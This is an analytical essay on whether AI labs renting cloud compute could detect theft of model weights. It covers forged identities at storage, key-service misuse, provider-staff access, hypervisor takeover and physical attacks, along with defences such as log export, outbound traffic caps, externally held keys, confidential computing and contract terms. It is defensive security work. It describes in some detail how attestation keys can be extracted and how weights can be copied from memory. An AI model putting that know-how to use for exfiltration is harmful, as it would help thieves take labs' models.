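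The missing cases probably also differ from the known ones. An intruder who wants money often has to do something conspicuous, but a spy who copies data once and leaves does not. Oracle's thief advertised the data, and the group that Fireworks blamed for its first breach was financially motivated. Greig reported that Google's incident responders have seen criminals run up more than $100,000 in fraudulent AI charges in a day. A customer can notice that on a bill.

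Disclosure rules also affect which incidents are in the sample. Uber filed notices with state attorneys general because the stolen data included personal information, but a provider that loses only technical data may settle the matter privately. Journalists and researchers then choose which incidents to pursue. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, listed several other recent breaches, including ones at 1Password and the AI cloud company Lightning AI, so even the public record contains more cases than these ten.

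The selection also makes providers' statements look worse than they may be overall, because first accounts rarely attract attention unless they later prove wrong. The cases show that early statements can be badly incomplete, but not how often they are.

Measuring a detection rate would require tests with a known number of attacks. Testers could stage the same intrusion at many providers, with permission, and count how many providers and tenants noticed before anyone told them. SemiAnalysis followed part of this design by starting with a set of 25 companies rather than with known breaches. But it was looking for weaknesses, and a provider can have a weakness and still notice an intruder who uses it.

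## Which provider failures an AI lab could see

An AI lab on rented machines could probably detect an intruder who used a false identity to read the lab's model weights from storage, because that read can leave a record in the lab's own logs. The lab would probably miss someone who copied the weights from a running machine's memory. Misuse of the provider's key service or staff accounts would leave the lab a record only in some cases.

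### Where the weights are

The most detailed public evidence about one lab's suppliers comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed it with the US securities regulator on 26 October, before a planned sale of shares. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rents computing mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that between May and October 2026 it agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion more from SpaceX. Anthropic also has deals with two smaller clouds, Nscale and Lambda. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the big cloud companies own the data centres and chips that Anthropic's models run on.

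Anthropic owns very little of this equipment. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). Its purchase commitments and leases totaled about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to an amended filing on 2 November (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

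Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic will set up its own data centres to depend less on the big clouds. But Forlini explains that other companies will secure the land, power and buildings, run the sites and lease the computing to Anthropic. The lab will be renting from different companies, and outside staff will still look after the machines.

Anthropic's cloud providers also sell Claude to their own customers. From January to September 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through them, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). To serve those customers quickly, a provider needs copies of the weights in many places. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, inferred from the long list of regions where Claude was available that its weights were stored in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft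 data centres.

OpenAI also rents much of its computing from Microsoft and other providers. Google trains its Gemini models largely in its own data centres, so it has the internal logs that a renting lab would lack.

### What Anthropic has said about its providers

In the S-1, Anthropic warns of the commercial risk that its main suppliers, which are also its competitors, may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs that could inform their own strategies. Its position on whether people at a provider could steal its model weights came out in a public argument over its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models.

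At the time, the policy required Anthropic to protect its more capable models against several kinds of attacker, including corporate espionage teams. In May 2025, the company excluded "sophisticated insiders" from that requirement, according to the policy's list of changes (Anthropic, 2026). The policy defined them as insiders who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

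Habryka argued on LessWrong that Anthropic was probably breaking its own rule. If an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft approved an espionage operation, he wrote, that company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to machines holding Claude's weights. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Another Anthropic employee said the threat was outside the policy's scope because provider staff with authorised access to the weights counted as insiders.

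Most readers would probably have taken "insider" to mean someone who worked for Anthropic, so Habryka had the stronger argument about the wording. That dispute is now mostly historical, because Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. How the policy defines an insider does not affect what a provider's staff could technically do or whether the lab would know.

### Five routes to the weights

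The State Department's alert required an interface that wrote a log, access to that log, and a baseline of normal activity. The table applies those conditions to five ways of stealing model weights from a provider.

| Failure | Log the lab would receive | What would look abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| A forged identity reads the weights from storage | Data-access log, if the lab has switched it on | An unfamiliar program or address, or a read that no job explains |
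| Someone misuses the provider's key service | Log of key use, if the request takes the normal route | A decryption request that no job explains |
| Provider staff use administrative access | Staff-access log, if the provider offers one and staff follow the procedure | Access without a related support request |
| An intruder defeats the software that separates tenants | None | Perhaps an unexplained pause or restart |
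| Someone tampers with a machine | None that the lab can check for itself | Perhaps a machine that goes offline for no clear reason |

### A forged identity at the storage service

Labs typically keep model weights as files in a provider's storage service, and a machine fetches them before it starts running the model. The service checks who is requesting a file and, if the lab has switched on the right log, records the requester's name, the file, the time and the network address. An attacker who reads the weights with forged credentials would appear in that log under the name of a real employee or program, as Storm-0558 did in the State Department's mail log.

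The lab is then more likely to detect an intruder if few people and programs normally read the files. In 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans to give researchers tools that did not touch the weights directly, to allow access only temporarily and with a colleague's approval, and to monitor that access automatically. It also planned to plant fake weights. Legitimate jobs have no reason to open them, so even a single read would be a strong sign of an intruder.

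A careful forger would pose as the program that loads weights onto machines rather than as a researcher, because that program reads the weights all day. The lab could still compare the storage log with its records of the machines it has started. If it started 40 machines on Tuesday and each reads the model once, the log should contain 40 complete reads, and a 41st would need an explanation. Microsoft's analysts exposed the 2023 forgery in a similar way, by comparing the tokens the company's mail service had accepted with those its identity system had issued.

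This works only if the storage belongs to the lab's account. If a cloud provider sells the lab's model through its own service, the weights may be stored in the provider's account, in which case the provider receives the log. The lab would see that log only if its contract gave it the right to.

### The key service

Providers encrypt stored files, and a large customer can usually control the key through the provider's key-management service. The arrangement generally has two layers. Call the weights *W*, a key made for that file *d*, and the lab's master key *K*. The storage service keeps two things:

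*C* = Encrypt(*d*, *W*)

*e* = Encrypt(*K*, *d*)

The master key stays inside the key service. To read the weights, a program fetches *C* and *e* and sends *e* to the key service, which decrypts it and returns *d*. The program then uses *d* to decrypt *C*. The key service can record the request, which gives the lab a second chance to notice a thief who has already passed the storage check.

But a thief may need only one request to steal a whole model, because once they have *d*, they can decrypt their copy of *C* anywhere without another request. Storage services may also reuse *d* for a while to make fewer requests, so the key log may not record every read.

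The more serious failure would be the theft of *K* itself. A thief with *K* could decrypt *e* on their own machine and leave nothing in the log of key use, just as Storm-0558 bypassed the record of issued tokens. The thief would still need to get *C* and *e*. Well-designed key services keep master keys in hardware security modules, but the lab has no log that would show whether one of these modules had failed.

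### Provider staff

A staff-access log, like Customer Lockbox, can miss an engineer who avoids the approved support tools, so the number of people able to avoid them matters.

Habryka thought that Anthropic's reading of "sophisticated insider" would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he had expected 50 to 100. An Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights, and thought fewer people had it there than inside Anthropic. Habryka was counting everyone who could get at the machines, while the employee was counting only people authorised to use the weights on them. Habryka's group is the one that matters for detection, because someone who can get at the machines could steal the weights without authorisation.

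The employee guessed that people who could log in to the same machines would find it quite hard to take the weights, but was not confident. Another participant in the discussion, who was much more confident, wrote that Amazon had built its Nitro servers so that no employee could reach customers' data, even for maintenance, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps.

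An independent review is better evidence than a provider's promise, but it doesn't help the lab detect an exception. If Amazon's claim is true, the lab's log is empty because there is no staff access to record. If someone has found a way in, the log is probably still empty, because Amazon wouldn't log a route it believes does not exist.

### The software beneath the lab's machines

Encrypting stored weights does not protect them while the model is running, because the machine ordinarily has to decrypt them first. On a rented machine, the provider's software often runs beneath the lab's operating system and controls which parts of memory each tenant can use. An intruder who takes over that software can read the lab's memory directly. The lab's operating system cannot log the read because it is not involved in it.

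SemiAnalysis's testers came close to this when they ran commands in another tenant, though that tenant was set up for the test. SemiAnalysis did not name the provider, so the result doesn't show how secure any particular lab's supplier is.

A lab that rents whole machines, or a dedicated cluster, doesn't have to worry about attacks from other customers on the same machine. The provider may still need software to start, update and repair those machines, and an intruder in the provider's network could attack that software. The lab might notice a pause or a restart, but large clusters have faults every day, so an analyst would need some other clue to treat it as an attack.

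### Physical access

Someone with physical access to a machine may be able to attach equipment to it, change its start-up software or read its memory. A technician who stole a disk of encrypted weights could not read them without the key, so memory is the better target.

Habryka thought it quite unlikely that Anthropic had cameras on its rented machines or tamper-proof records of who had touched them. Even if it did, he argued, it could hardly verify what the provider told it about where the machines were or what the cameras covered. The participant who defended Amazon's servers replied that standing next to a machine is different from having access to its data. Habryka pointed to the long history of successful attacks by people with physical access to hardware, and to a paper in which Anthropic described the protections that data centres would need. He said most of those protections were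 not yet standard practice.

Neither side had tested a machine that held Claude's weights. Habryka's argument is persuasive for a skilled team with plenty of time and the provider's cooperation, but much less persuasive for one dishonest technician on a night shift.

He put the chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would attempt such a theft within a year at about 6%, and compared the possible scandal to Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Max Hodak, who argued with him about it on Twitter, thought the chance was close to zero because executives would go to prison and the company would suffer permanent damage. The 6% is a personal guess, and Hodak's point about incentives is strong. Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic and earn money from selling Claude. An intelligence service that recruited a provider's employee would have fewer reasons to hold back, and the theft would more closely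 resemble Storm-0558. In either case, the lab would have no reliable record of the theft.

### One model, two thefts

Suppose a lab called Lantern has a model of one trillion weights at one byte each, or one terabyte in total. Lantern keeps the model in a provider's storage service as 100 files, encrypted under a master key in the same provider's key service, and has switched on the logs for both services. One server with enough memory to hold the whole model has been answering customers' questions since Monday.

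At 02:10 on Thursday, a thief presents a forged token that names one of Lantern's engineers. The storage service accepts the token and returns the 100 files. The key service also accepts it and decrypts the file key. On Friday, in a separate attack, another thief takes control of the provider's software beneath Lantern's server and copies the decrypted weights from the server's memory.

| Record | Thursday: forged identity | Friday: copy from memory |
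|---|---|---|
| Lantern's storage log | 100 reads in the engineer's name, from an unfamiliar address | No new entry, because the server loaded the model on Monday |
| Lantern's key-use log | One request in the engineer's name | No new entry, because the weights in memory are already decrypted |
| Operating-system log on Lantern's server | Nothing, because the thief did not use the server | Nothing, because the copying took place beneath it |
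| Provider-internal logs | A token that the identity system never issued, if the provider compares the two | Possibly a command on the host, if the provider records such commands |

On Thursday, Lantern has good evidence. The engineer can say they were asleep, and the list of files shows that the thief took everything. Lantern would still need the provider's records to tell whether the thief used a forged token or a stolen password. If Lantern had left the storage log off, it would have only a single line about a key request, and turning the log on afterwards would not recover a record of the earlier reads. The Commerce Department had the same problem with its mail.

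Friday's theft gives Lantern nothing to investigate. The provider's internal logs might record the intrusion, but Lantern has no reason to ask for them.

Even Thursday's evidence could arrive too late. One terabyte is 8,000 gigabits, so over a connection of ten gigabits per second the copy takes

8,000 ÷ 10 = 800 seconds

or a little over 13 minutes. If the first read sets off an alarm and an analyst needs an hour to rule out a harmless explanation, the thief has had the model for about three-quarters of that hour.

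### How far email is a guide to weights

Microsoft saw Storm-0558 use its forged tokens only on email, and nobody has shown that the stolen key gave access to anything else. But the breach shows that a provider's identity system can accept an intruder's forged tokens without the provider noticing. A lab that relies on such a system to guard its weights is exposed to the same kind of failure, whether or not this key could have given access to them.

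A baseline of normal access should be easier to build for weights than for mail. The State Department had to account for every application that opened mail across the department. A lab's customer-facing system might need only one program to read the weights, always for the same purpose. Weight files are also so large that a complete read is easy to notice.

Reads of a model are less regular in research than in serving customers, because training jobs save unfinished versions as they run and other jobs read them back to test or adjust them. These unfinished versions may also be worth stealing. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, against $2.4 billion to serve its customers. Most of this spending therefore went to work in which unusual reads are more common.

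Anthropic's use of several providers adds to the work. It has built software that assigns jobs to different kinds of chip across its clouds, which Forlini describes as a way to cut costs and reduce dependence on any one supplier. That protects Anthropic if a supplier fails or raises its prices. It does the opposite for secrecy if each supplier holds a complete copy of the weights, since a thief needs to succeed at only one of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of four providers has a 2% chance per year of a failure that exposes the weights, and that the failures are independent. The chance of at least one in a year is

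1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

so the lab's risk is almost four times that of a lab with one such provider.

Labs have more influence over their providers than most of the 2023 victims had. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud alone is about $121.3 billion, according to Rijo, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites reports that one Google deal covers up to a million chips. A customer of that size can expect dedicated clusters and direct contact with the provider's engineers, and it can ask for records that an ordinary tenant would never get. Even the Commerce Department received only parts of Microsoft's logs, but it was asking during an emergency, whereas a lab can negotiate before it signs a contract.

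Direct contact would shorten an investigation only if the lab had something to report and the provider understood it. The State Department contacted Microsoft the day its alert fired, but Microsoft still took ten days to discover that the group was forging tokens.

The greatest difference between email and model weights is how much the victim loses in one successful theft. New mail keeps arriving, so a spy has to keep coming back, and each day of access the victim cuts off protects some future messages. RAND, a research organisation that has studied how to protect AI models, concentrates on weights because they result from large investments in data, algorithms and computing. A thief who makes one complete copy gets the product of all that work and has no need to return, at least until the lab trains a better model.

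Storm-0558 had access to some victims' mailboxes for at least six weeks. In that time, a thief could copy Lantern's one-terabyte model at about 2.2 megabits per second, slower than many home internet connections. State's analysts noticed the intruder much sooner, about two days after the first access they later identified. But at the speed of Thursday's theft, a thief could copy the model more than 200 times in two days. Microsoft could shut Storm-0558 out of the mailboxes by withdrawing a key, but withdrawing access would not disable a copy of the weights on a thief's own machines.

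## What an AI lab can do about failures it cannot see

An AI lab can limit the damage from a provider's failure even if it never detects the failure. It can keep copies of its logs where an intruder at the provider cannot delete them, restrict how fast data can leave the machines that hold its model weights, and keep the decryption key away from the provider. Before signing a contract, it can also negotiate for warnings and evidence. These measures would help a good deal against a remote intruder like Storm-0558, but much less against a skilled team with physical access to the machines.

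| Measure | Failure in the Storm-0558 case that it answers | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own copies of logs | Most victims had no past records of access to their mail | The provider has to create the record first |
| Caps on outbound traffic | The group had weeks to copy mail | An intruder may control whatever enforces the cap |
| Keys held outside the provider | One key lost by Microsoft opened mailboxes at 22 organisations | People with physical access can attack the hardware that receives the key |
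| Contract and audit terms | Commerce received only parts of Microsoft's logs | A provider cannot report what it has not noticed |

### Records outside the provider's reach

A lab's storage log normally stays in the lab's account at the provider. A thief who could forge a token for one of the lab's administrators might read the weights and then delete the log, or switch it off beforehand. The lab can protect against deletion by copying each record within minutes to a store that it runs itself or rents from another company. That store needs its own logins, because the same forged token would open it if staff signed in through the provider's identity system. It should also block changes to records, and their deletion, for a fixed number of years.

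In their July 2023 advisory, CISA and the FBI listed exporting logs as one of two ways for federal agencies to meet their 30-month retention rule. The other, a retention setting inside Microsoft's service, is less useful to a customer worried about Microsoft itself. Thirty months would have been long enough in this case. State called Microsoft on 16 June 2023, and 30 months before that was December 2020, four months before the group's known access to Microsoft's corporate network began. A victim with exported logs from that whole period could have checked for itself whether anyone had read its mail since 2021.

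For model weights, these records take up little storage. Suppose Lantern, the imaginary lab whose one-terabyte model consists of 100 files, starts 40 servers a day. Each server reads every file once, which adds 4,000 records a day to the log. At one kilobyte per record, three years of logs would take up about 4.4 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

Because there are so few legitimate readers, Lantern can set an alert for any new combination of user, program and network address. To go unnoticed, an intruder would have to imitate all three and act when a new server was due to start.

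Lantern also needs to know if records stop arriving, as they did for some Microsoft customers in 2024. It could have a program read a harmless file every ten minutes, which should create a record each time, and sound an alarm when one is missing. This would reveal a general fault or a log that someone had switched off, but not an intruder who removed only their own records before the export.

An exported log contains only what the provider recorded and shared, so it would not help a lab detect weights being copied from a server's memory or from the provider's own account.

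### Caps on outbound traffic

Model weights are large, so a lab can slow a thief down by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold them. For a file of *S* bytes and a connection of *r* bits per second, the copying time in seconds is

*t* = 8*S* ÷ *r*

Lantern's model is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, a copy takes 80,000 seconds.

| Outbound speed | Time to copy one terabyte |
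|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |

To choose a cap, the lab can start from how long an intruder might keep access, which was about seven days in State's case. For a copy of Lantern's model to take longer than that, the cap would have to be below

8,000,000 megabits ÷ 604,800 seconds ≈ 13 megabits per second

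Some servers can work within such a low limit because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. Suppose one Lantern server produces 5,000 fragments of text a second for all its users, at four bytes each. That comes to 0.16 megabits per second, and a thief limited to that speed would need about 19 months to copy the model.

But if Lantern has 1,000 such servers, their combined limit is 160 megabits per second. A thief who controlled them all could take a different part of the model from each and finish in about 14 hours. Lantern would therefore need to limit the total traffic to any one destination as well as the traffic from each server. The thief could also halve the time by shrinking each weight to half a byte before sending it, though this would reduce the model's quality somewhat.

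Limiting data transfers is harder on research machines, because unfinished models and training data constantly move between them. The lab would have to allow large transfers within a cluster while keeping a low limit on what leaves it.

Anthropic introduced caps of this kind with Claude Opus 4, as part of a set of protections it announced on 22 May 2025, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the caps as "preliminary" and places them among more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The company's systems can block unusual traffic that might be a theft. Anthropic expected to lower the caps over time until even a thief who had taken over much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed.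 It also said that the work had forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which had helped it detect and respond to threats.

Anthropic designed these protections mainly for non-state attackers. Its policy at the time, which Habryka quoted, covered state-sponsored programmes only if they used broad, untargeted techniques. Storm-0558 chose its victims carefully and exploited a flaw that Microsoft had missed, so a similar group would have fallen outside that standard. The caps might still slow such a group, but Anthropic did not promise that they would.

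Anthropic also doesn't explain in its announcement who enforces the caps on rented machines. A cap run by the provider fails if an intruder takes over the provider's controls.

| What enforces the cap | Useful against | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's network settings | A thief who has taken over the lab's programs | The thief controls the provider's network or can pose as the lab's administrator |
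| The lab's software on the rented server | A thief who has taken over one program on it | The thief controls the provider's software beneath the server |
| A lab-owned device on the cable out of the cluster | Either kind of thief, if all traffic has to pass through it | There is another way out, such as the provider's maintenance network |

The lab-owned device is the best choice, but it is in the provider's building, so the lab has to trust the provider's staff not to run a cable around it. A cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the data out on a disk.

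Caps on servers would not have slowed the theft in the forged-token example, because the thief downloaded Lantern's files directly from the storage service, which may have far more bandwidth than Lantern's servers. Lantern could tell the service to accept requests only from its private network, but the provider would enforce that rule too. To protect the files from a failure of the provider, Lantern has to keep their encryption key outside the provider's systems.

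### Keys that the provider does not hold

Amazon and Google both let customers keep an encryption key outside the provider's cloud. In the usual arrangement, the provider stores the lab's encrypted model weights and the encrypted file key, while the lab keeps the master key in a device it controls. When a program needs the weights, the provider's key service sends the encrypted file key to the lab's device, which returns the decrypted key or refuses. Someone who steals all the keys in the provider's key store does not get the master key. The lab also has its own record of every request and can block all future requests by disconnecting the device.

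Some providers also let a customer create a key and upload it. The customer controls how the key is made, but the provider has a copy. An uploaded key would therefore be exposed to the same sort of loss as the 2016 signing key, which Microsoft made and held itself.

Holding the key outside the provider's cloud doesn't help much if the lab's device relies on the provider to identify who is making a request. Suppose a thief uses a forged token to request the weights. The provider's system forwards the request in an engineer's name, and the device returns *d* because that engineer is authorised. The lab has to check something independent of the provider's identity system, such as a second person's approval or the state of the machine that will receive the key.

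For the same reason, an encryption key held outside Microsoft would probably not have protected the State Department's mail. Exchange Online has to decrypt messages to display and search them. It treated Storm-0558 as the mailboxes' owners, so it would have requested the key and decrypted the messages for the group.

### Releasing a key only to attested hardware

Confidential computing lets a lab give the key to a particular piece of software on a rented machine, while the provider's software beneath it should be unable to read the key or the weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a version that combines Intel processors with Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's calculations. A lab that added its own key server could release the key in these steps:

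1. The lab builds the software that will run the model and calculates a hash of it, called a measurement.
2. The provider loads that software into a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory and measures the software as it starts.
3. The GPUs start in a confidential mode. The hardware encrypts the connection between them and the processor, and the connections from one GPU to another.
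4. The lab's key server sends the machine a random number.
5. The machine creates a temporary pair of keys and keeps the secret half in its protected memory. It returns a report that contains the measurement, the random number and the public half. The processor signs this report with a key that Intel vouches for, and the GPUs supply reports that Nvidia vouches for.
6. The key server checks the signatures, the measurement and the random number. The GPUs release the keys for their own encrypted connections only after the whole chain of reports passes.
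7. The key server encrypts *d* with the temporary public key and sends it. The machine decrypts *d* and uses it to decrypt the weights inside its protected memory.

The key server has to check the signature and also compare the measurement with the lab's approved software, because a genuine processor will sign a report about any program, including a thief's. A lab that forgot this comparison would make the same kind of mistake Microsoft made when it left the issuer check out of Exchange Online.

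Suppose that Lantern's approved software has the measurement 7F3A and that four machines ask for the key:

| Who is asking | Signature | Measurement | Random number | Does Lantern release the key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rented server with Lantern's software | Valid | 7F3A | Current | Yes |
| A rented server with altered software | Valid | 52C0 | Current | No |
| A thief replaying an old report | Valid | 7F3A | Out of date | No |
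| A thief with a stolen attestation key | Valid | 7F3A | Current | Yes |

This would have changed the outcome of both thefts from Lantern. The thief with the forged token could have downloaded the encrypted files, but the key server would not have released *d* without an attestation report. The thief who took over the provider's software could have copied the server's memory, but only in encrypted form. Of the four kinds of measure, only this one directly protects weights in memory from an intruder in the software below.

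The weakness is in the last row of the table, where the thief has extracted the attestation key from a genuine processor and can sign false reports with it, much as Storm-0558 signed false tokens. Researchers have now shown that people with physical access can do this.

### Physical attacks on confidential hardware

The designs generally assume that nobody physically tampers with the machine. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting facts about large AI models, assumes that an attacker controls all the provider's software, but it leaves out attackers who swap the GPUs or attach a device to the connection between the processor and its memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, also excludes attackers who open a chip's packaging to probe the connections inside.

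*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential computing system, cites an attack called Battering RAM, which researchers presented at a 2026 security conference. They spent about $50 building an interposer, a device placed between the processor and its memory. It behaves normally while the machine starts and checks its memory, then makes two memory addresses lead to the same place, so that an attacker can use one address to reach encrypted data belonging to the other. The interposer worked on DDR4, an older type of memory.

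In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that worked on the newer DDR5 memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They recorded encrypted traffic between the processor and the memory and used it to recover attestation keys from Intel machines. With those keys, they could produce false attestation reports that passed as genuine. They also showed that such reports could undermine Nvidia's GPU protection by making a customer believe that a model was running in a confidential machine when it was not.

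Extracting an attestation key is more serious than attacking one rented server, because a thief could buy a server, extract its key at home and pose as a machine in the provider's data centre. The lab can make this harder by accepting attestation reports only from machines it knows it has rented. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a stronger check, which uses evidence that a confidential machine is running in a real data centre. Either check could stop an outsider with a server at home, but neither would stop a dishonest technician in the right data centre, because the machine is where it should be.

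Some attacks on confidential machines need no special equipment. *Proof of Cloud* cites Heracles, an attack on AMD's system, and TDXploit, which attacks Intel's by running a protected program one step at a time and watching its use of the processor's fast memory. An intruder in the provider's software could try methods like these remotely. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with updates, so the lab's key server should also refuse machines with outdated firmware.

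Still, confidential computing would make an operation like Storm-0558's much harder. The group worked over the internet from rented servers and, as far as anyone knows, never entered a data centre. To attack a well-maintained confidential machine, a similar group would need an unpatched flaw, an accomplice in the building or an attestation key extracted from other hardware.

A lab has less reason for confidence in attestation when its cloud provider designs the AI chips. With Intel and Nvidia hardware, the lab relies on two manufacturers that do not run the data centre. Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon, two of its cloud providers. An attestation report for one of those chips might still expose an intruder or a careless employee, but the lab would be relying on the provider to vouch for itself.

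RAND recommended confidential computing for model weights in its 2024 report on securing them, before the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks. There is little public evidence that labs have since adopted it for their largest models. Anthropic's 2025 announcement does not mention it, and the summary of its longer report lists four other security improvements: traffic caps, two-person approval, stricter control of changes, and limits on which software staff computers can run. Microsoft has moved its consumer signing service to confidential computing, but signing tokens is a much smaller job than running a large model across many GPUs.

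### Contracts that produce evidence

A lab can't build a technical control for everything inside the provider, so it also needs the right to be told. CISA and the FBI advised customers in 2023 to review their contracts with every cloud provider and include four things:

- the security controls that the customer considers appropriate
- monitoring and logging of the systems that the provider manages for the customer
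- monitoring of the provider's own presence and activity in the customer's network
- notice of confirmed or suspected malicious activity

The word "suspected" is useful, because a provider can spend weeks confirming an intrusion. Otherwise the list is too general to settle a dispute. It sets no deadlines and leaves the two sides to decide what monitoring is "appropriate". A lab could write more exact terms from what went wrong in 2023:

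| Subject | What happened in 2023 | A possible term |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Microsoft told Commerce a week after State had raised the alarm | The provider warns the lab within 24 hours of suspecting that an intruder can reach its weights |
| Past logs | Logs normally kept for 30 days left the start date uncertain | The provider keeps relevant logs for two years and stops all deletion once either side suspects an intrusion |
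| Findings | Commerce could not make its own assessment from Microsoft's selected data | The provider gives the underlying records to the lab or to an examiner whom both accept |
| Staff access | Customers received no record from the engineer's account that Microsoft believes led to the key | The provider records everyone who can reach the lab's machines, including through emergency tools |
| Corrections | Microsoft took six months to correct its crash-dump explanation | The provider corrects a significant error within ten days of discovering it |

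The independent examiner would be especially useful for shared systems such as a signing service, whose logs the provider has good reason not to give to every customer. The examiner could read them under a duty of confidentiality and report whether they support the provider's account.

Audits work best when auditors ask for specific facts. Before the 2023 intrusion, an auditor who asked Microsoft for the age of every signing key that its services still accepted would have found the 2016 key. An auditor could also have asked Microsoft to sign a test token with a consumer key, name an organisation's user in it and present it to Exchange Online, which would have accepted it. Microsoft would then have learned that the issuer check was missing. If an auditor had asked only whether Microsoft managed its keys securely, the company might have given a reassuring description of its policies.

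The lab and provider could also agree to test detection directly. Testers would use a made-up identity to read a decoy model, and only a few managers on each side would know about the exercise. The lab would learn whether its own alert fired, whether the provider noticed and how long each took. One exercise would reveal a broken alert or a missing log, but it would not give a reliable detection rate.

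Contract terms can't help with an intrusion that neither side notices. In 2022, Microsoft could not have warned anyone about the stolen key because it did not know about the theft. Compensation is also a poor remedy for stolen weights, since the thief keeps the copy whatever the provider pays.

### The standards due in January 2027

The new safety controls that American labs are about to adopt are unlikely to fill the gap. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. A timetable published in December gives them until 31 December 2026 to hire external auditors and until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

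The standards concern how the companies' models behave. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the controls as monitoring what models can do, whether they behave as intended and whether they break into other systems. The summary doesn't mention the theft of model weights or the companies that host them.

Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle did not sign the accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft's leaders and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the lunch where the other companies agreed to it. Google and SpaceX, which both supply computing to Anthropic, did sign, but their commitments cover the models they develop, and nothing in the published timetable extends them to machines they rent out.

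The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A lab could ask its new auditor to examine its hosting contracts and key storage, but the auditor would need the provider's permission to inspect the provider's systems. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the labs among them could use those meetings to propose rules for hosting.

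### The case for relying on the provider

Large providers have far more security staff than any lab. They also see attacks on many customers and can use what they learn from one customer to protect the others. Microsoft did this in 2023, when it searched for other victims after the State Department contacted it.

This is a good argument for letting the provider run most of the defences, but a weaker one against the lab running its own checks, because a customer can know its own normal activity better than the provider, as the State Department did with its mail. A lab's team can also concentrate on a few files, and most of the measures above add to the provider's defences without replacing them.

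Leaving the cloud altogether could easily make a lab less secure. It would have to run its own identity system, replace keys, guard buildings and detect intruders without a provider's help. Organisations that ran their own mail servers were not safer from Chinese espionage. In early 2021, hackers broke into tens of thousands of Microsoft Exchange servers that customers ran themselves, after a Chinese group began exploiting flaws in the software. SemiAnalysis's tests also suggest that a lab might get worse protection by moving from a large cloud to a small one.

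Keys held outside the provider have the same problem on a smaller scale. The lab's key server becomes a valuable target, and a lab that guards it badly could lose the key without any failure at the provider. If the server breaks down, new machines cannot load the model. A lab should run its own key server only if it can run a small, critical system at least as carefully as a good provider would. For many smaller labs, exported logs and low traffic limits would be a more sensible start.

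More logs also help little if nobody studies them, as the Board found with MailItemsAccessed. A lab can reduce this problem by starting with the log that records reads of finished weights, which is short and regular. Traffic caps and key checks need skilled people to set them up, but they keep working when no analyst is watching.

The shortage of computing capacity is harder to overcome. Forlini wrote that Anthropic's success depends on access to computing. A lab that urgently needs chips may accept a provider's standard contract, especially if a competitor is ready to take the same machines. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says that Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller lab because it has spread its work across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. But he distinguishes capacity that a lab has contracted for from capacity that has power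 and permits and is running. A lab gains little bargaining power from an alternative supplier whose data centre is unfinished.

A long commitment further weakens a lab's bargaining position once it has signed. Kahn noted that Anthropic must pay for its computing even if demand from its own customers slows, so it cannot easily leave a provider that refuses to share its logs. A lab has the most influence just before it signs, so by then it should have agreed terms with the provider on breach notification, log preservation and access to investigation findings.
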